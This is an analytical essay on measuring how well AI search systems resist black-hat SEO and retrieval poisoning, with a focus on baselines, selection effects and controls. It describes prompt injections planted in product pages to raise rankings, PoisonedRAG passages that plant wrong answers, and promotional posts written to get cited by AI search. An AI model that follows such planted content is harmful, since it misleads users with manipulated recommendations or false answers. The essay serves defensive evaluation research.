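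There is a reasonable case for counting all of these as blocks, because the attacker wants a link in the answer and these answers contained no references. Refusing to help someone find illegal goods is also a deliberate safeguard, even if nobody designed it to stop search spam. Chen, Hong and colleagues describe the filtering as unintentional.

But a system decides whether to search before it has seen any pages, so the decision can depend on whether a query is dangerous but not on whether a page is spam. When ChatGPT misjudges a query and doesn't search, it misses the best page on the subject as well as the spam. The keyword-stuffing and link-farm attacks used harmless queries, taken from popular search terms on Google Trends, yet ChatGPT ran no search for 62.0% and 61.5% of them, respectively.

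The understanding stage can show a high filtering rate even when nobody is attacking. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the sources AI systems cite on mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models. GPT-5.4-mini searched in 50.3% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in about 88.2%, and Perplexity's Sonar, which can't skip searching, in all of them. The SEO-Bench formula would count the requests without a search as blocked attacks, giving the models filtering rates of 49.7%, about 11.8% and 0%. When GPT-5.4-mini didn't search, its answers still averaged more than 1,300 characters, so a user might not notice that it had consulted no sources.

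Settings and product updates also change the rate. On one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, the model chooses whether to search. On an older one it always searches, so the first filtering rate there would be zero. MediaPost, citing data from the marketing-software company Semrush, reports that the share of ChatGPT sessions with search enabled ranged from 15% to 66.3% over the period studied. The version of ChatGPT in SEO-Bench ran on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI has long since replaced with newer models, so the 75.8% figure probably doesn't apply to any current product.

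Counting unsearched queries as blocks also makes ChatGPT's record look better tested than it is. ChatGPT had 242 chances to cite an attack page, not 1,000. It cited none, which is still a good result, but a system that leaked as much as Komo would have cited only about four in 242 searches.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) counts refusals in the opposite way. The attacker plants text meant to make a system's answers useless, and one measure is how often this triggers an explicit refusal. The planted text causes those refusals, whereas in SEO-Bench the user's own query does. Even so, whether a refusal is a good result depends on what the attacker wanted.

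A better approach is to report declining to answer as a separate outcome. *The RAT* (2026), a statistical model for evaluating retrieval systems, does this and also separates cases where retrieval worked from cases where it failed. Two of the three language models tested declined much more often after retrieval had failed, as they should. For SEO-Bench, the same approach would report separately that ChatGPT refused 23.2% of queries, misread 52.6%, and ran searches for the remaining 24.2% without citing an attack page. Only the last group tests how ChatGPT handles spam pages.

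### Ordinary pages drop out too

AI search systems discard most of the pages they retrieve, whether or not those pages are spam. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT consults 26 pages per question on average and cites three, so it drops about 88%. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that several platforms cited between 1.7% and 34.0% of the search results returned to real users. By SEO-Bench's measure, those are filtering rates of 66% to 98%. The 85.2% average for attack pages falls within that range, so it is not evidence on its own that the summarising stage recognises spam.

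Perplexity allows a closer comparison. It dropped 64.7% of the attack pages it retrieved, or about 11 of 17. Strauss and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four, so they dropped 60–70% of ordinary pages. Seventeen pages are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two studies used different questions. But if Perplexity had an effective spam filter at this stage, it should have dropped attack pages at a visibly higher rate than ordinary ones.

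Retrieval raises the same difficulty, since any search leaves out nearly every page on the web. Yin and colleagues dealt with this by attacking only products their system had already retrieved. Retrieval therefore started at 100%, and any loss came from the alteration. When the attack appended a block of instructions, the keyword-based retriever found the product in only 50.5% of cases. SEO-Bench has no such baseline for AI search, so its retrieval rate reflects both resistance to spam and the low odds of any particular page being retrieved.

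Chen, Hong and colleagues also ran a second analysis that partly allows for ordinary losses. Using queries for illegal content, they measured what share of the retrieved pages was illicit, and then what share of the cited pages was. Suppose a system retrieves 100 pages, ten of them illicit, and cites 20. If it drops illicit pages at the same rate as any others, it will cite two of them. The stage filtering rate for illicit pages is then 80%, which sounds impressive, but their share is 10% both before and after. The share falls only if the system drops illicit pages more often than the rest:

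share after ÷ share before = citation rate for illicit pages ÷ citation rate for all retrieved pages.

On Komo, the illicit share fell from 4.36% of retrieved pages to 1.53% of cited ones, so an illicit page was about a third as likely to be cited as the average retrieved page. On Perplexity, the share fell from 0.69% to 0.35%, so an illicit page was about half as likely to be cited. On Open WebUI, it fell from 10.98% to 0.23%, so an illicit page was roughly a fiftieth as likely. These drops are much better evidence of selective filtering than the 85.2%, because citing few pages doesn't by itself lower the illicit share.

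Two of the study's averages have problems. The study reports an average illicit share of 4.89% among retrieved pages, but the seven published values average 4.32%. It also reports that, on average, 70.8% of the remaining illicit content disappears between the references and the text of the answer. That average counts Gemini as a 0% reduction, even though Gemini had no illicit references to remove. Without Gemini, the figure is about 80%. Treating this undefined ratio as 0% counts against Gemini, whereas the missing retrieval data for ChatGPT and Gemini counted in their favour in the stage rates. These problems don't change the broad finding that the illicit share falls at each step.

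Shares can also reveal spam that the stage rates do not count. In the main test, ChatGPT cited none of the SEO-Bench attack pages, yet 2.00% of its references in this analysis were illicit. The stage rates track one particular page per query, so an attack counts as blocked even if a different spam page takes that page's place. Some of the 2.00% may be false alarms by the program that classified the pages, but a perfect blocking rate does not mean that a system's references are free of spam.

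A falling share of illicit pages doesn't explain why a system drops them. Chen, Hong and colleagues note that many of the dropped attack pages mixed in unrelated material and so matched the query poorly. Position in the results may also matter. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first, 12.2% of those in sixth to tenth place and 3.5% of those in eleventh to twentieth. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) reports a weaker effect, with two newer versions of ChatGPT still citing 24.0% and 19.0% of the pages beyond position 15. If illicit pages tend to rank low, honest pages in the same positions might be dropped just as often.

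## What does a comparison with Google show?

A filtering rate of 99.78% means that very few spam pages got through. It doesn't show that AI search is safer than a traditional search engine, which might have left out most of the same pages. Chen, Hong and colleagues compare AI search systems with Google and write that the AI systems "significantly outperform traditional search engines" in resisting black-hat SEO. But they took every test attack from Google's own results, so the test contains no page that Google had kept out.

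### How the researchers chose the attacks

The researchers searched Google for 11,800 keywords. They took 2,499 terms for illegal or prohibited things from earlier studies of search spam, and used Google Trends to find 9,301 popular searches from November 2024 to April 2025. For each keyword, they saved the top 50 results, including page contents and any redirects. That gives at most 590,000 results, so the paper's figure of "over 500M" websites should probably be 500,000.

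Five automatic classifiers, rebuilt from earlier research, then each checked for one type of black-hat SEO. The cloaking classifier, for example, fetched a page once as Google's crawler and once as an ordinary visitor, and compared the two versions. The semantic confusion classifier flagged a page only if one model classified its topic as harmless and another classified the page as malicious, each with more than 90% confidence.

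The classifiers found 1,602 valid pairs of a keyword and a black-hat page, or about one for every 370 results. This is the closest the study comes to measuring how well Google resists spam, and it isn't a bad score, but the comparison with AI search doesn't use it. The researchers kept 200 pairs of each type. The pairs for semantic confusion, redirection and cloaking came from the illegal terms, and those for keyword stuffing and link farms came from the popular searches.

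The classifiers also made mistakes. The researchers checked 100 of the pages each classifier had flagged and measured its *precision*, the share that really were black-hat pages. Precision was 99% for redirection, 92% for link farms, 89% for keyword stuffing, 87% for cloaking and 77% for semantic confusion. If the final sample is equally accurate, about 888 of the 1,000 pages are real attacks.

Of the other 112, about 46 are labelled semantic confusion, which was the most successful type of attack. Komo cited nine of those 200 pages. Its failure rate on real attacks was 9 out of 154, or 5.8%, if all nine were real attacks, and zero if they were all mislabelled ordinary pages. Ordinary pages are probably more likely to be cited than attacks, so these labelling errors may have made AI search look slightly worse than it is.

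### Google fails every time by design

The test included only attacks that had already appeared in Google's top 50. Google's failure rate is therefore 100% by construction, and an AI search system that left out a single page would have had a lower rate. This bias is a *selection effect*, which arises because the researchers chose the cases by their outcome on one of the systems being compared.

Suppose there are 100,000 spam pages and two equally good search engines, X and Y. Each lets 1% of the pages through, and their mistakes are unrelated. A researcher collects the 1,000 pages that got past X and looks for them on Y. About ten turn up, so Y seems to block 99% of the pages that X missed. If the researcher starts with the pages that got past Y instead, X seems to block 99%. Real search engines share some of their mistakes, which would make the apparent advantage smaller. It would disappear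 only if both engines let through exactly the same pages.

Even Google would probably have done better on a second try. A page's rank depends partly on lasting features, such as its text and links, and partly on luck, such as which rival pages exist that week and whether Google's spam filters have detected it yet. Pages collected while they rank highly have often had good luck, which tends not to last, so on average they rank lower later. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. For the same reason, the students with the best marks in one exam do a little worse, on average, in the next.

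Ordinary Google results also change over time. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran the same queries about two months apart and found a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 between the two sets of links. For lists of equal length, this means roughly 62% of the first set remained. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 100 queries twice at the same moment and found an overlap of 0.78, so about 12% of the links differed. Spam pages may well disappear faster, since Google tries to remove them.

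Chen, Hong and colleagues give no date for their tests of the AI systems, so the delay is unknown. They also reported all 1,602 sites to Google. If Google removed some of them before the AI tests, any AI system that relies on Google's index would have appeared to block those pages without doing anything itself.

Success is also defined differently for Google and the AI systems. On Google, a spam page only had to reach the top 50. More than 97% of clicks go to the first page of results, according to research that Grossman and colleagues cite, so hardly anyone would see a page in 43rd place. On the AI systems, the page had to appear among the final references. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared eight search products and found an average of 4.3 links per AI answer. An attack therefore needed one of 50 places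 on Google, but one of about four in a typical AI answer.

### Attacks that could never enter the sample

A fair comparison would sort spam pages by what both engines did with them. For every 1,000 attacks in SEO-Bench, the average result was roughly this:

| | AI search cites the page | AI search leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| In Google's top 50 | 2 or 3 | 997 or 998 |
| Not in Google's top 50 | Never sampled | Never sampled |

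Which engine resists spam better depends on whether more spam gets past only Google or only AI search, since pages that get past both count equally against both. SEO-Bench has no data on spam that gets past only AI search.

Such attacks probably exist. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a network of 1,985 accounts that publish paid promotional articles on three Chinese content platforms. They then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, the kinds of questions the articles were written to answer. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known accounts, while the upper one also includes genuine coverage of the network's clients.

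These articles are very different from the spam in SEO-Bench. Many are product rankings, with titles such as "which brand of liver-support tablets is best". Among placements for lesser-known clients, 96% promote ordinary goods and services, compared with a fifth or less of the spam in earlier studies of Chinese search. SEO-Bench drew 600 of its 1,000 attacks from searches for illegal things, and none of its classifiers is designed to detect paid rankings. SEO-Bench would probably have missed these articles even if Google had ranked them first.

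Liu, Hong and colleagues, a team that includes three of the SEO-Bench researchers, published posts designed for AI search on public platforms (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). Eight of ten AI search products cited their posts about an invented concept within seven days. In a related test on other topics, a self-hosted WordPress blog had no citations after a week, even with 40 posts. A spammer who runs a network of private sites, as many black-hat SEO operators do, might therefore fail on AI search where someone with a few free accounts succeeds.

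An invented concept is an easy target because there are no competing pages about it. Neither study checked whether Google's ordinary results also showed the promotional pages, so their results can't establish which type of search is more resistant to manipulation. They do show that a sample of old Google spam leaves out attacks that work on AI search.

### Sending the rewritten queries back to Google

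Query rewriting is another possible explanation for the high filtering rate. Five of the AI systems revealed the rewritten queries they used in place of the original keywords. When Chen, Hong and colleagues entered these queries into Google, 98.16% no longer returned the spam page.

They also measured how much the wording had changed, using an edit distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). For a 20-character keyword, a distance of 0.1 means that about two characters changed.

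| Edit distance from the original keyword | Rewritten queries for which Google returned the spam page |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 9.52% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 9.55% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.64% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.48% |
| All | 1.46% |

A filtering rate of 98.16% would leave 1.84%, not 1.46%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, Google filtered out almost all of the spam once it received the same queries as the AI systems. Its 98.16% rate is very close to the AI systems' average of 98.2% at retrieval. The match is partly coincidence, since the two figures cover different sets of systems, but this test gives little evidence that the AI systems' retrieval filtered spam any better than Google's.

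The researchers conclude that rewriting protects users and call it an "effective and lightweight countermeasure". Another explanation is that each page ranks only for the exact words the researchers typed to find it. Almost any other wording would then miss the page, whether a language model or a person chose it, and most Google users who look for the same thing in their own words would be safe too.

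Both explanations could be partly right. Someone who types the exact keyword into Google may see the spam, while an AI search system changes the keyword and so avoids it. How much this protects people depends on how many type the exact keyword. That number is probably large for the popular searches from Google Trends, but it could be very small for the illegal terms, which came from earlier research papers.

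Some of the pages may also have dropped out of Google before the researchers sent the rewritten queries. This could explain why 90% of the pages were missing after even the smallest edits, but not why the spam page appeared about 20 times as often after the smallest edits as after the largest. Ordinary results change much less when a query is reworded. Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic changes to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", and compared Google's results with the originals on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top ranks. The reworded queries scored 0.74, while two runs of an identical query scored 0.86. So either spam pages are unusually sensitive to wording, or many of them had already dropped out of Google.

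Two controls would help to separate these explanations:

- **The original keywords, rerun on Google on the same day.** If they still returned 60% of the spam pages, rewriting would have cut the rate from 60% to 1.84%, a reduction of 97%. If they returned only 10%, the reduction would be 82%, and most of the pages would have disappeared before rewriting could have any effect.
- **Human paraphrases.** Volunteers could read a description of what the searcher wants and type their own queries into Google. If 40% of their queries returned the spam page, then rewriting by a language model really would offer extra protection. If only 2% did, the pages would depend on exact wording, and human rewording would work just as well.

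### How many ordinary pages disappear too?

AI search systems discard many ordinary pages too, so the test also needs a *benign control page*, an ordinary page chosen in the same way as the attack page. Here, the control is an honest page from the same Google results.

In the most direct comparison, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in Google's own top five results for medical questions. Grossman and colleagues compared full first pages of results for 7,439 queries and found an average Jaccard overlap with Google's ordinary results of 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.16 for Gemini.

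A Jaccard overlap is not the share of Google's pages that survive, but it can be converted. If Google returns *g* pages, the AI system cites *a* pages and the two lists overlap by *J*, the number of shared pages is

J × (g + a) ÷ (1 + J).

With averages of 8.75 pages for Google and 9.24 for AI Overviews, this gives about 2.7 shared pages. AI Overviews therefore left out about 69% of the pages on Google's first page, and Gemini left out about 71%. For product keywords from Amazon, where the overlap with AI Overviews was only 0.08, AI Overviews left out about 85%. These estimates are rough because they are calculated from averages instead of for each query.

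Results for other systems vary more. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared websites rather than individual pages on 1,000 queries such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". The average overlap with Google's top ten was 15.2% for Perplexity and 4.0% for GPT-4o. On more than half of the queries, GPT-4o cited none of the websites in Google's top ten, and SEO-Bench's method would count all of those websites as "blocked".

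The overlap between AI search and Google depends heavily on how it is measured. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports a 68% overlap between the 100 websites that AI Overviews and ordinary Google results each cite most often across all queries. But two systems can both rely heavily on Wikipedia and still return mostly different pages for any one question. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the websites in AI Overviews were outside Google's top ten, while *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit that puts the share outside the first page at nearly 30%. A benign control would need to measure the share of Google's pages that AI search drops, which neither of the last two figures does.

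List length also affects the overlap score. If an AI system cites four pages and all four are in Google's top ten, the Jaccard overlap is only 0.4, even though the two lists agree as much as their lengths allow. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) therefore also uses containment, which divides the number of shared pages by the length of the shorter list and would be 1 in this example. In an actual comparison of four AI search products on ten prompts, the average containment was 0.021, so about 98% of the shorter list was missing from the longer one, with no attack or spam filter involved. Ten prompts about a single type of software are a very small sample, but the result suggests that a 98% filtering rate could come from ordinary differences between systems.

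AI search systems would leave out most of Google's top 50 simply because their lists are short. Even if an AI answer took all of its 4.3 citations from the top 50, it would omit at least 91% of those pages. However, SEO-Bench's 98.2% refers to the pages that a system retrieves, and those lists are often longer than the final references. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for ordinary pages in Google's top 50.

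Suppose that 95% of ordinary pages also disappear at the retrieval stage. Then 5% of ordinary pages survive, against 1.8% of spam pages, and 1.8 ÷ 5 = 0.36. A spam page is 36% as likely to survive as an ordinary one, so the system has reduced spam by 64% relative to ordinary pages. The result depends heavily on the assumed loss of ordinary pages:

| Ordinary pages that disappear | Spam survival ÷ ordinary survival | Effect on spam relative to ordinary pages |
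|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.8 ÷ 30 = 0.06 | 94% reduction |
| 90% | 1.8 ÷ 10 = 0.18 | 82% reduction |
| 95% | 1.8 ÷ 5 = 0.36 | 64% reduction |
| 98.2% | 1.8 ÷ 1.8 = 1 | None |
| 99% | 1.8 ÷ 1 = 1.8 | Spam is 80% more likely to survive |

A filtering rate of 98.2% is therefore compatible with very strong resistance to spam, with none, or with a preference for it. In SEO-Bench, Perplexica and Khoj have some of the highest filtering rates at retrieval. But Chen, Hong and colleagues found that over 60% of the links from systems such as these were unreliable, because the systems had made up web addresses. A system that makes up its links will rarely return any particular page, including a spam page, so its filtering rate can be high even if it doesn't resist spam.

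The researchers might be able to add the missing control with very little work. They had saved Google's top 50 results for every keyword, and for seven of the nine systems they could see which pages the system retrieved. For a spam page in 30th place, they could take the ordinary pages in 29th and 31st place and count how often the system retrieved those. If they kept the AI systems' full lists of results, they wouldn't need to run any new searches. The neighbouring pages would also have gone through the same delay between the Google search and the AI test.

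### What would show that AI search is more resistant?

SEO-Bench is a good test of the narrower question of whether existing spam carries over to AI search. Its attacks are real pages that had appeared in a major search engine's results, and the researchers ran them against complete systems without adding new spam to the web. They found that old spam rarely carries over. Google fails every time because only pages in its results were eligible, but that doesn't matter for this question, and neither does the reason the pages disappear. Someone who switches from Google to an AI search system and types the same keywords will see far fewer of these particular links.

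Testing the broader claim that AI search resists spam better than conventional search requires more baselines, the simplest being a second conventional search engine. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on 100 queries, using the same rank-weighted scale, and found a similarity of 0.14, lower than Google's similarity to AI Overviews (0.23) or Gemini (0.21). Bing might therefore miss most of the SEO-Bench pages simply because its results differ from Google's. The AI systems' 98.2% would be unremarkable if Bing missed 98% of the pages, but impressive if Bing returned half of them.

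The same check would help with the open-source systems, which get their results from outside search services such as Tavily and SearXNG. Chen, Hong and colleagues attribute the low number of successful attacks partly to these services. Entering the keywords directly into each service would show how much protection the AI adds.

Researchers could fill in the empty half of the table above by sampling in reverse, collecting spam pages that AI systems cite and then looking for them on Google. On its own, this method would make AI search appear to fail every time, because the sample would include only pages that AI systems had cited. Researchers would therefore need to sample in both directions with the same keywords and classifiers.

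Researchers could also run all 11,800 keywords through both kinds of search and count the spam in all the results. At 4.3 citations per keyword, an AI system would cite about 50,700 pages. If it cited spam as often as spam appeared in Google's top 50, about 138 of those pages would be spam. A much lower number would be real evidence of greater resistance. Google's first page would be a fairer standard than its top 50, though, because it probably contains less spam. They could then use benign control pages to check whether the AI systems had avoided spam in particular or had just picked different pages.

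Two studies compared AI and conventional search without choosing cases by their outcome on Google, and neither found the large advantage for AI search that SEO-Bench seems to show. Zhang and colleagues sent 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI search systems, and checked the cited websites against a database of malicious domains. The AI systems were no safer than the conventional engines, even though they cited fewer pages. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI systems were not significantly more likely than its ordinary search to cite websites with security threats. Both studies counted dangerous websites rather than black-hat SEO, and they mostly used everyday queries, so AI search could still be better at resisting the kind of spam in SEO-Bench.

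## What do a clean run and other controls add?

Comparing an AI search system with Google mixes the effect of an attack with every other difference between the two systems. To isolate the attack, a researcher can give the same system the same question under the same settings, once with the attack content and once without it (the clean run). If nothing else changes, any difference between the two answers comes from the attack.

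The clean run and the attacked run have to use the same system. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) tested 200 prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, running each prompt 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it. Changing the country mattered less on average than changing the system, but it noticeably altered the answers to about one prompt in six. A clean run on ChatGPT is therefore a poor baseline for an attack on Perplexity, and a clean run for Germany may be a poor baseline for a user in the United States.

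The hardest part is making sure that nothing else changes, because AI search systems often give different answers to identical searches.

### Why identical searches give different answers

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates several causes of this variation. A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability and usually picks one at random, choosing likelier ones more often. A different word early on can lead to a different search query, and so to different pages.

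Developers can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable option. Even then, the output can vary, which *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes to rounding. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits of the result. If two words are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model picks. Web pages can also change between runs, whatever the model's settings.

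When an AI search tool answers the same question differently from one run to the next, the search step can matter more than the writing step. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, an AI search tool for Reddit, three times in a row. For questions from large communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs retrieved exactly the same posts, and 89.6% of those pairs gave nearly identical answers. Of the 8,657 pairs that retrieved different posts, only one gave nearly identical answers.

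Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a weaker link between sources and answers. Even when two ChatGPT runs used the same search query and cited the same sites, their lists of recommendations differed somewhat. But the researchers could see only the sites that ChatGPT cited, and it may have read others.

Shortening the time between runs doesn't make the results much more consistent. In *Don't Measure Once*, runs within 24 hours of each other had a Jaccard index of 0.32–0.43 for overlap in cited sources, about the same as from one day to the next. The overlap in brands was 0.33–0.48.

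### A baseline is a distribution

In the data from Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, two runs of the same prompt named different items first 32% of the time. If a researcher counted an attack as successful whenever the top recommendation changed, an attack that did nothing would have an ASR of about 32% on these prompts. A stricter rule, such as requiring the attacker's product to come first, would give fewer false successes, but a real product sometimes comes first by chance.

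A clean baseline is therefore a set of frequencies, such as "first in 40% of runs, listed lower in 35% and absent in 25%". Estimating these takes more runs when the competition is close. Eight runs almost always identified the leader when it was ahead by at least 40 percentage points. When the top two were within 10 points, eight runs identified the leader only 51% of the time, and 25 runs did so 60% of the time. If a product overtakes a close rival after an attack, the change may therefore be due to chance.

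Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recommend testing many prompts, each before and after the change. Some prompts get much more stable answers than others, and prompts written by researchers got more stable answers than those taken from real chatbot conversations. A test that uses only researchers' prompts may therefore underestimate random variation.

The imaginary air purifier shows how much matching can help. The system recommended it for 5 of 100 questions in clean runs and for 12 under attack. If these were two separate samples of 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point difference would run from about −1 to 15 points, so the attack might have had no effect.

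If the same 100 questions were used both times, the researcher can also count how many answers changed in each direction:

| | Gained the recommendation | Lost it | Net change | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the attack did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 7 | 0 | +7 | 1.6% |
| Case B | 10 | 3 | +7 | 9.2% |

Case A is fairly good evidence that the attack works, and case B is weaker evidence, although both have the same totals. Repeating the clean run would also show how many recommendations appear or disappear between runs without any attack.

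Saving the retrieved pages and reusing them in both runs removes much of the random variation. But this is the frozen context that Yin and colleagues warned about, and it misses attacks that fail because they make their own page harder to find. To test the whole system, researchers have to let it search each time and use more runs to make up for the extra variation. Alternating clean and attacked runs keeps gradual changes in the web from affecting only one side of the comparison.

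### Measuring the natural ranking first

*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an early study of ranking attacks on AI search, treated the baseline as a distribution. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues collected manufacturers' web pages for eight products in each of 50 categories. They gave a language model all eight pages from a category and asked for a recommendation. The product it mentioned first scored 8 points, the next 7, and so on. They repeated the test ten times per category, shuffling the pages each time, to get a range of natural scores for every product.

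The shuffling mattered because every model tended to favour pages that came earlier in its input. If the attacked page had always come first and the clean page had been in a random place, part of the attack's apparent effect would have come from the attacked page's position.

They also swapped names and pages, rewriting each product's page to describe each of the other products in turn. With GPT-4 Turbo, a Samsung tablet ranked highly with almost any page, while the page for a tablet from the lesser-known brand CHUWI ranked poorly under almost any name. Product names and page content both affected the ranking, but their relative importance varied between models and product categories.

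Only then did they attack. They took the product with the lowest average score in each category and added a prompt injection to its page. Another language model wrote and refined the injections. The average scores rose as follows:

| Model | Average gain in points | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 57.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 82.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 95.7% |
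| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76.2% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54.2% |

The last column divides the gain by the distance between the natural score and the maximum of 8. For GPT-4 Turbo, this ratio implies that the products started at about 2 and ended at about 7. Without the baseline, a reader couldn't tell whether a product scored 7 because of the attack or because it was already popular and the attack hardly helped.

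Choosing the lowest-ranked product makes some regression to the mean likely. If all eight products were equally likely to take each place, their true average score would be 4.5, but the lowest of their averages over ten runs would typically be about 3.5. That product would tend to gain about a point when tested again, even without an attack. The gains in the table are far larger, so regression to the mean can explain only a small part of them. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the order of work is still good.

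### Why invented products have a baseline near zero

Researchers often promote invented products, partly to avoid harming real companies. An invented name also keeps the baseline near zero, as in Chen, Ren and colleagues' clean runs, because nothing else mentions the product. Researchers can then attribute nearly every recommendation of the product during an attack to the page they added.

Kriplani and Wang (2026) apply this idea very strictly in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*. Each of 1,000 ordinary articles has a clean version and altered versions that differ from it by one sentence, which mentions one of 60 invented brands. The test questions never name the brand, so if it appears in an answer, it probably came from that sentence.

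Real brands have higher baselines, which vary from brand to brand. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked three AI systems shopping questions about the Italian market and sorted 1,176 brands by how often people search for them on Google. On average, a brand in the least popular fifth appeared in under 1% of answers, while one in the most popular fifth appeared in 1.2% to 5.3%, depending on the system. This gap was almost the same with web search on or off. These averages cover all the questions in a sector, so a famous brand's baseline could be far higher on a question that suits it.

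When the baseline is zero, an attack's effect can be measured as a difference in percentage points but not as a ratio. If an attack raises an invented brand's mention rate from 0% to 3%, the difference is 3 points, but the ratio would require dividing by zero. If a single clean run happens to mention the brand, a ratio can be calculated, but it depends almost entirely on that one mention.

Results for invented brands don't transfer directly to real ones. Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the brand and product names on one page. That page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real names and 3.65 under invented ones. The same attack might therefore work better for a company that already appears in the model's training data, although a company that already ranks first can't rise any higher.

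The low baseline also depends on what the system would read in place of the attack page. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested three models on sets of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. Chu and Hou had checked the invented names by searching the web and asking language models whether they recognised them. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

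Chu and Hou then compared one real and one invented brand, and gave the invented brand a slightly better rating, price, number of reviews or ingredient description. With the smallest advantage they tested, the invented brand won 64–80% of the time. The test used no hidden instructions or persuasive language. So an invented product may have a baseline of 0% when its page is absent, but a much higher one when the system reads an ordinary page that makes it look slightly better than its rivals. A clean run without any page can't separate the effect of an attack from that of a plain product description.

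### Adding a defence to the comparison

Tests of defences need more than one clean run, because a defence can change the answers even when nobody is attacking. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) therefore run every question with clean and with poisoned search results, each with and without the defence. The question, the attacker's target answer and the language model stay the same across all four conditions.

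The experiment used 100 questions from each of two standard collections: HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several documents, and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. The attack was PoisonedRAG, which plants passages that match a question and state a wrong answer. The model, Llama 3 8B, received the top five retrieved passages. An answer counted as *target-positive* if it contained the text of the attacker's answer.

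One of the defences was an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining ones and its own knowledge. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, the number of target-positive answers out of 100 was:

| | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean results | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned results | 60 | 60 |

Even without an attack or a defence, 17 answers to HotpotQA questions contained the attacker's text, perhaps because the wrong answer is often a name that also appears in legitimate sources. On Natural Questions, only 2 answers did.

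Dahal and Xiong define five quantities, each as a share of all questions:

- **Prevention (P)** is the share of poisoned answers that are target-positive without the defence but not with it.
- **Introduction (J)** is the share that are target-positive only with the defence.
- **Net reduction (N)** is P − J, the overall fall in target-positive answers under attack.
- **Clean-side change (H)** is the rise in target-positive answers that the defence causes when the results are clean.
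- **The contrast** is N + H.

TrustRAG prevented 20 target-positive answers and introduced 20 others. Altogether, 40 answers contained the target both with and without the defence, and 20 contained it in neither case. The total therefore stayed at 60:

N = 20 − 20 = 0.

If a report gave only the share of successful attacks that the defence stopped, the figure would be 20 ÷ 60, or 33%. That would be correct, but users would still see the attacker's text as often as before.

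### Why a contrast of 12 doesn't mean protection

On clean results, TrustRAG raised the number of target-positive answers from 17 to 29, so H = 12 and the contrast is 0 + 12 = 12. The contrast measures how much the defence shrinks the gap between poisoned and clean results, which was 60 − 17 = 43 without the defence and 60 − 29 = 31 with it. The gap shrank only because the clean answers got worse, so the positive contrast is not an improvement here.

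A perfect defence and a terrible one can have the same contrast. A perfect defence would lower the poisoned total from 60 to 17 and leave the clean answers unchanged, so N = 43, H = 0 and the contrast is 43. If a defence instead made the system give the attacker's answer to every question, both totals would rise to 100, so N = −40, H = 83 and the contrast would still be 43.

Dahal and Xiong give these results for one planted passage, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. KeywordAgg, adapted from the RobustRAG defence, answers from each passage separately and combines the keywords. The prompt control is just an instruction to the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

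| Questions | Defence | N | H | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | KeywordAgg | 0 (−10 to 9) | −10 (−17 to −3) | −10 (−25 to 3) |
| HotpotQA | Prompt control | −12 (−21 to −4) | −13 (−20 to −6) | −25 (−39 to −13) |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 0 (−12 to 13) | 12 (5 to 21) | 12 (4 to 22) |
| Natural Questions | KeywordAgg | 22 (15 to 28) | 1 (0 to 3) | 23 (16 to 29) |
| Natural Questions | Prompt control | −6 (−14 to 1) | −1 (−4 to 2) | −7 (−16 to 1) |
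| Natural Questions | TrustRAG | 18 (10 to 26) | 9 (6 to 12) | 27 (18 to 36) |

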